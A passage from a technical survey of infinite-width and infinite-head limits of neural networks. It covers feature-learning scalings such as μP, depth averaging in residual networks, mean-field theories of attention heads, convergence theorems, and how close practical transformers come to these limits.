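This proof does not require the weights to stay near their starting values, and in the experiments the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights did change. However, it relies on the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel staying away from zero, so it is more informative about whether training succeeds than about which features the network learns.

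### Which scalings learn features

The factors 1/√M and 1/M are the cases ρ = 1/2 and ρ = 1 of a general output factor $M^{-\rho}$. Suppose the learning rate is set so that the prediction changes by order 1. Each of the M units changes the prediction by an amount proportional to the learning rate times $M^{-2\rho}$, so the learning rate has to be of order $M^{2\rho-1}$. A single unit then moves by the learning rate times $M^{-\rho}$, which is of order $M^{\rho-1}$.

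| Exponent ρ | Output before training | Movement of a unit | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | grows without bound | – | none |
| 1/2 | Gaussian | tends to 0 | kernel |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | tends to 0 | tends to 0 | kernel |
| 1 | tends to 0 | order 1 | feature learning |
| Above 1 | tends to 0 | grows without bound | none |

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, prove a more general version for networks of any depth. They give each layer one exponent for a fixed multiplier and one for the size of the starting weights, and add another for the learning rate. They call a choice of exponents stable if nothing diverges as the width grows, and nontrivial if the network's function changes during training. Every stable and nontrivial choice has an infinite-width limit, in which either the features of the last hidden layer change during training or the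 limit is a kernel limit, but not both. In every limit where the features change, the untrained network outputs zero.

The usual default settings lead to the kernel limit. Their learning rate has to shrink like 1/width to keep training stable, and the features then stop changing in the limit. Yang and Hu propose the maximal update parametrization (μP), a scaling in which every layer changes as much as possible without diverging. For one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

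A factor of 1/M in every layer does not work for deeper networks. If the starting weights are independent with mean zero, the sums over units in the middle layers largely cancel, so the signal each layer passes on would vanish as M grows and the network would stay at its starting function. μP therefore keeps weights of size 1/√M in the middle layers and uses the smaller size, 1/M, only at the output.

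Yang and Hu computed the limit exactly for two tasks that depend on learned features. One is learning word vectors, tested on analogies, and the other is recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, the infinite-width network that learns features did better than the kernel limits and finite networks, and the finite networks' results approached those of the infinite-width network as they became wider. The kernel limit's vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while feature learning separated cities from states.

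Their limit keeps the steps of gradient descent discrete and holds the number of steps fixed as the width grows. It covers Gaussian starting weights and needs few assumptions about the activation function, but it gives no rate of convergence.

### Averaging over depth in residual networks

Each layer of a residual network adds a small change to a vector h of K numbers that runs through the whole network. With L layers and M units per layer, the change in layer ℓ is

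$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \frac{\alpha}{LM} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \phi(h^{\ell-1}, z^{m,\ell}),$$

where $z^{m,\ell}$ holds the weights of unit m in that layer and α sets the overall scale. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, shows that such a network has a mean-field limit as L goes to infinity even if M stays fixed, and even if M = 1.

Successive layers take over the averaging that width provides in a shallow network. The vector h changes by only order 1/L per layer, so many neighbouring layers read nearly the same input, and their starting weights are independent. One layer's random deviation from its expected change has a variance of order α²/(L²M). Over L layers the variances add up to α²/(LM), as if the network had a single layer of LM units. In the limit, h follows the differential equation

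$$\frac{dh}{ds} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(h, Z(s))\right],$$

where s runs from 0 to 1 through the depth of the network and Z(s) is a random unit at depth s.

After a fixed number of gradient steps, the error of the output is at most of order

$$\frac1L + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{LM}}.$$

The 1/L term comes from replacing a smooth path by L steps, and the 1/√(LM) term comes from the random weights. Training makes the units dependent, but only weakly, which Chizat shows by another propagation-of-chaos argument. In earlier work the second term was of order 1/√M, so a small error would require very wide layers. In an experiment with 100 training steps, 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM) fitted the measured error well. For 100 layers, the fitted error is 0.024 with one unit per layer and 0.004 with 100 units.

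The scale α plays the same role as in the shallow network. The units learn features if α stays fixed, but move less and less as it grows. Each layer's change then becomes linear in its weights, although the path of h through the layers remains nonlinear.

When each unit is an ordinary hidden unit that reads and writes the K numbers in h, the random part of the error is of order √(K/(LM)). The same ratio governed the head matrix, but with M in place of LM. In a network with L = 80 layers and M = 4K, √(K/(LM)) is about 0.056, compared with 0.5 for a single layer with M = 4K.

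Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let K grow too, which adds an error of order 1/√K. Their theorem requires K to be at most proportional to M. For a given number of weights P, the best shape gives an error of order $P^{-1/6}$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many weights. Measurements of the vector h matched this rate. The output converged faster, at a rate they conjecture to be $P^{-1/5}$. As in the shallow case, the main weakness is the constants, which grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps.

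### Tests at practical widths

The bounds don't show whether networks of practical size are close to the limit. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested this by training networks of increasing width under μP and comparing them with the widest one. They mostly trained on each example only once, as is common for language models.

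| Data | Training | Width at which loss curves nearly agree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (small images) | one pass | about 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | four passes | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (text) | one pass | about 4,000 |

These widths are within the range that practitioners use. The agreement extended to predictions on individual test examples and to the internal features. On the harder tasks, narrow networks followed the wide ones early in training and then fell behind. Wider networks kept up for longer. The gap also grows with training time in the theory, although it grew gradually in these experiments.

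The scatter between random starts accounted for only part of the difference between narrow and wide networks. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks should remove most of the scatter, because the fluctuations in the central limit theorems have mean zero, but in the experiments one wide network still did better than an ensemble of narrow ones. At small widths, the systematic error that averaging leaves was much larger than the scatter. The central limit theorems do not include this error, since it belongs to the next order of the expansion in 1/√M.

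The agreement was weaker when the networks trained repeatedly on the same 200,000 images. Their training losses still differed at the largest widths, though the differences in test performance shrank towards zero.

*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) studies how weight matrices change during training. The infinite-width theory predicts that training leaves most of a weight matrix's singular values in their random starting distribution and moves a few outside it. The singular values did this in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, and networks of width 256 developed much like networks of width 2,048.

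On ImageNet and in language models, training instead reshaped the whole distribution of singular values. Lauditi and colleagues attribute this to the large number of outputs in these tasks. The theory holds the number of outputs fixed while the width grows, but a language model can have more output tokens than hidden units per layer.

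## Attention heads

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain sums over attention heads. Their input is a sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches, with token i represented by a vector $x_i$ of K numbers. An attention layer passes information between tokens through M heads, each with its own weights.

Head m multiplies every token vector by three weight matrices, which gives each token a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all with d numbers. It then compares the query of token i with the key of every token j and turns the resulting scores into weights:

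$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{a_{il}}}.$$

The second formula is the softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. Scores of 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The head's output for token i is the weighted average $\sum_j p_{ij} v_j$, which a fourth matrix maps back to K numbers. The layer sums the outputs of its M heads. In a language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

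### More heads or larger heads

Transformers usually have K = Md, so adding heads or enlarging each head makes them wider. The two ways of widening them lead to different limits.

Suppose that a token attends to two tokens with perpendicular vectors, and that every entry of a query or key starts with mean 0 and variance 1. Each score then has variance 1. For large d, the weight on the first token varies independently across heads, with mean ½ and a standard deviation of about 0.26. As the number of heads M grows with d fixed, the weights still vary this much from head to head, but their average converges to ½, with a standard deviation of about 0.26/√M.

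*Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proved that the output of an untrained attention layer becomes a Gaussian process as the number of heads goes to infinity, while a single head gives a non-Gaussian output. In the example, once the weights p and 1 − p are known, the output of one very large head is Gaussian with a variance proportional to p² + (1 − p)², which lies between ½ and 1. Since p is random, the output is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths. Its fourth moment is about 3.12 times its squared variance, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. For a sum over M such heads, the ratio is 3 + 0.12/M.

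According to Petit and colleagues, this Gaussian limit sends the key and query size d and the hidden-layer widths to infinity along with the number of heads M, under the usual softmax scaling, so it does not isolate the effect of adding heads. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) objects on practical grounds that real transformers have a finite number of heads and often show non-Gaussian behaviour.

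Increasing the dimension d of each head, unlike adding heads, makes the initial attention weights more uniform if the scores are scaled by 1/d, as μP requires, instead of 1/√d. Each score then has variance 1/d before training. At d = 64, the weight in the example has a standard deviation of only 0.044, so every head averages the two tokens almost equally.

As the head dimension d grows, the change that training makes to the scores does not vanish, but it becomes the same in every head. A score q·k/d is an average over d coordinates, as are the other quantities that drive a head's training. These averages settle on fixed values that are the same for all heads, so the heads follow identical equations. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) derives this limit and concludes that a layer with many infinitely large heads behaves like a single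 head.

The prediction was tested on an image transformer with 16 heads, trained for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5M. The variance of the attention scores across heads shrank as 1/d² with the factor 1/d, but did not shrink with 1/√d. The 1/√d scaling keeps the heads different, but it has no infinite-size limit under stochastic gradient descent, because the gradients diverge with d after two or more steps.

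### The infinite-head limit during training

Bordelon and colleagues hold d fixed and let the number of heads M go to infinity. They find that the heads in each layer become statistically independent and that their scores, queries, keys and values follow a common probability distribution, which changes during training. At small d this distribution is not Gaussian even before training.

The scaling inside the network is 1/√M, with 1/M only at the final output, as in μP, so the amount a layer adds to each coordinate of a token vector stays random in the limit. The inner product of two token vectors, divided by their length K, becomes deterministic because it averages over all the heads. The network's outputs depend on these averages, so they also evolve deterministically, although each head still behaves randomly.

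This result covers transformers of any fixed depth, including their layers of hidden units. Bordelon and colleagues derive it with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics, and state it informally, so it is not a theorem like the results below. They hold the number of training steps fixed as M grows and assume stochastic gradient descent. For Adam, the optimiser most transformer developers use, they have only scaling arguments.

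Their experiments measured how fast finite networks approach the limit. In an untrained image transformer with eight layers and d = 4, the squared error of the inner products between token vectors fell as 1/M. They also tracked the error during training in two-layer transformers with d = 4, trained on CIFAR-5M from ten random initialisations for each number of heads. Because a network with infinitely many heads can't be trained, they approximated the limit by averaging the outputs of their widest networks.

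More heads generally gave a lower test loss and less variation between initialisations. Early in training, the squared difference between a network's outputs and the stand-in for the limit fell in proportion to 1/M, the rate expected from independent heads. Later in training, it fell more slowly as M grew. Bordelon and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work that attributes such a slowdown to low-rank errors in the averages of finite networks. The stand-in also includes any systematic error that the widest networks share, so the true distance to the limit could be larger.

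They also trained small language models on web text, starting with four layers, 8 heads and head size d = 8. Adding heads lowered the loss by a similar amount whether the attention scores were scaled by 1/√d or 1/d. Enlarging the heads helped much more under 1/√d, which fits the prediction that heads become redundant under 1/d. Differences between heads are one plausible cause, but the scaling also changes other aspects of training.

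### A law of large numbers for sampled heads

Theorems about many attention heads usually assume that the sum over heads is divided by the number of heads, M, so the layer's output itself converges as M grows. The layer's state is then a distribution over head weights, as it is for hidden units in the mean-field limit.

Liu and Herty (2026), in *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, treat a transformer as a continuous flow in which depth plays the role of time. They draw M heads independently from a fixed distribution, and the draw does not depend on the tokens. If all heads lie in a bounded region, the root-mean-square distance between a token's path and its infinite-head path is at most

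$$C(T)\,\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}},$$

where T is the total depth and C(T) grows quickly with it.

The proof first fixes one token position and one distribution of surrounding tokens. If no head's output is longer than B, the average over M independent heads differs from its mean by at most B/√M in root mean square. The flow can carry a token anywhere in a ball, so the error must be small throughout the ball. A grid with spacing 1/√M has roughly $M^{K/2}$ points, and bounding the error at all of them at once increases the bound by a factor of about √(K log M). Grönwall's inequality then converts the bound on the velocity error into a bound on the path error.

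The theorem needs no coupling argument for the heads, because they do not affect one another during a forward pass. It covers only networks with freshly sampled heads, because training would make the heads dependent. The model also uses the same heads at every depth, whereas real transformers have separate weights in each layer.

Liu and Herty state, without a rigorous proof, that gradient-flow training with M heads approaches the mean-field equation. They prove that the limiting equation has exactly one solution at all training times if it includes a penalty on the squared weights. The argument has a weak point when training includes noise, because the forward estimates assume that the heads stay in a bounded region, and Gaussian noise moves some of them out of any such region.

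### Trained heads under cross-entropy

Huan and Yuan (2026), in *A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training*, compare trained heads with the limit of infinitely many heads. Their model is a single attention layer that predicts the next token, without hidden units, residual connections or normalisation. Each head produces one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax of the logits averaged over heads gives the predicted probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token. The matrix that maps token vectors to logits stays fixed.

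The first theorem bounds the gap between the lowest loss M heads can reach and that of the infinite-head layer by a constant times 1/√M. The proof draws M heads independently from a nearly optimal distribution. If no head's logit vector is longer than B, the expected distance between the average of the M vectors and its expected value is at most 2B/√M, and the loss changes by at most twice that distance. At least one set of M heads must do as well as the average set, so M heads with an excess loss of at most 4B/√M exist.

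The paper's lemmas allow a better rate. The error of the sampled average has mean zero, so its first-order effect on the expected loss is zero. The second derivative of the cross-entropy in any direction is at most ½, so the excess loss with M heads is at most B²/(4M). For B = 10, the first bound guarantees an excess loss of at most 0.1 with 160,000 heads, and the second guarantees it with 250. Both bounds apply to the best possible weights, which training may not find.

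The second theorem covers stochastic gradient descent. The M heads start as independent draws, and each step of size ε uses one randomly chosen sequence of S tokens. Up to a fixed training time T, the loss of the finite layer differs from that of the limit by at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(\sqrt{D} + \sqrt{\log M} + z\right) + \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\left(\sqrt{S} + \sqrt{\log(T/\varepsilon + 1)} + z\right)$$

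with probability at least $1 - e^{-z^2}$, where D is the number of weights in one head. The proof is a coupling argument. The first term comes from replacing gradient flow with finite steps, the second from the random choice of data and the third from the finite number of heads.

As with hidden units, a larger M does not reduce the first two terms. For the whole bound to fall at close to the 1/√M rate, ε has to shrink roughly as 1/M. The factor √S is also large in practice. With S = 1,000 tokens and M = 128 heads, √(S/M) is 2.8 before multiplying by the constant. The √S factor may be an artefact, since the proof bounds the largest error over all positions while the loss averages over them. The theorem also assumes that the weights never leave a bounded region, which rules out Gaussian starting weights.

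Even infinitely many heads can lose their diversity after long training. Huan and Yuan also study limits in which all heads end up with identical weights, and give a condition on second derivatives under which nearby distributions collapse onto such a point. This is consistent with the diversity that Bordelon and colleagues found, because their result concerns a fixed number of steps.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a fixed number of heads as the token vectors grow. There, too, the heads do not specialise at first but move together towards the average of the signals in the data.

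### Reaching a global minimum

As with hidden units, the loss of a single layer is convex in the distribution of heads, and Petit and colleagues extend their global-convergence theorem to a softmax attention layer. The theorem still assumes that the infinite-head flow converges and that the starting distribution leaves no region of the weight space empty. They also assume, but do not verify, that every non-optimal distribution meets a technical condition.

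The model simplifies the problem in two ways. It trains the value matrix and treats the product of the key and query matrices as a single trainable matrix, because the gradients of separate key and query matrices violate the growth conditions in the proof. It also lets this product have any rank, while in a real head the rank is at most d.

The result carries over to a large finite number of heads M, however long training runs. The infinite-head layer comes close to the minimal loss at some finite time, and a layer with enough heads has nearly the same loss then. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so the finite layer's loss stays near the minimum from then on. The theorem does not give the number of heads needed.

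Liu and Herty also prove convergence for a single layer, without assuming that the flow converges. They add noise to training and require a convex loss and a log-Sobolev inequality, which here ensures that the noisy flow approaches its equilibrium exponentially fast. A strong enough weight penalty guarantees the inequality. Training then reaches the minimum of the penalised loss plus an entropy term, which disappears as the noise goes to zero.

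With several layers, the output is no longer linear in the distribution of heads, so convexity is lost. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with infinitely many layers and a separate distribution of heads at every depth. The key matrix is fixed to the identity, and the query has an added bias. If the value matrices start in a bounded region, the training flow exists and is unique.

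Their convergence theorem requires the tangent kernel of the value matrices to be positive at the start of training, where λ₀ is its smallest eigenvalue averaged over depth. If the starting loss is below a constant times (λ₀/n)³ for n training examples, the loss falls to zero exponentially at a rate proportional to λ₀/n. The kernel is positive for almost all randomly drawn sets of tokens if the starting distribution of heads is broad enough. Liu and Herty have a similar local result for deep networks that use the same heads in all layers.

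Bordelon and colleagues find that, as the number of layers L grows, the weights inside each attention layer keep learning if the change in each layer is scaled by 1/L, but freeze if it is scaled by 1/√L. The continuous-depth models of Barboni and colleagues correspond to the 1/L scaling.

Only one of these theorems gives a rate in M for trained heads:

| Result | Setting | Effect of a finite number of heads |
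|---|---|---|
| Liu and Herty | Forward pass with sampled heads | Error of order √(log M / M) |
| Huan and Yuan, first theorem | Best possible weights, one layer | Excess loss of order 1/√M |
| Huan and Yuan, second theorem | Stochastic gradient descent, one layer, fixed time | Error of order 1/√M, plus step-size terms |
| Petit and colleagues | Gradient flow, one layer | Vanishes as M grows, without a rate |
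| Barboni and colleagues | Gradient flow, infinitely many layers | The theorem describes the limit directly |

### Head counts in practice

Transformers have few heads compared with the number needed to approximate these limits closely. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 in each layer, GPT-3 (2020) has 96, and the largest Llama 3 model (2024) has 128. In the example with two tokens, the average attention weight of an untrained layer would typically differ from its limit by about 10% with 28 heads and 5% with 128. Reducing the difference to 1% would take about 2,700 heads.

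The effective number of heads is smaller still when groups of heads share the same keys and values, as in the Qwen and Llama models. The Llama model's 128 heads have only 8 separate sets of keys and values. The outputs of heads in the same group are dependent from initialisation.

The measured errors look better for the loss than for the outputs. When Bordelon and colleagues trained larger transformers for one pass over CIFAR-5M, starting from a base with 16 heads, the loss curves were very similar for different head counts. In their language models, which had up to 128 heads, the gains from extra heads seemed to be levelling off, but these models were tiny, with a final loss of around 5, so they are weak evidence about large ones. Under the 1/M law, going from 16 to 128 heads reduces the typical error in the outputs by a factor of only 2.8 early in training, and by less later.

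The convergence theorem of Barboni and colleagues also allows a finite number M of heads at each depth, but the kernel then has rank at most MK, so it can be positive definite only if MK is at least the total number of training tokens. The largest Llama 3 model has 128 heads and K = 16,384, which would allow about two million tokens, while such models are trained on trillions.

Long training makes the infinite-head theory harder to compare with real networks, because the theory fixes the number of training steps as the number of heads M grows, while developers usually train larger models on more data. Bordelon and colleagues expect finite-size errors to become significant in that case, and they note that large networks in practice do not generally operate close to their limits.
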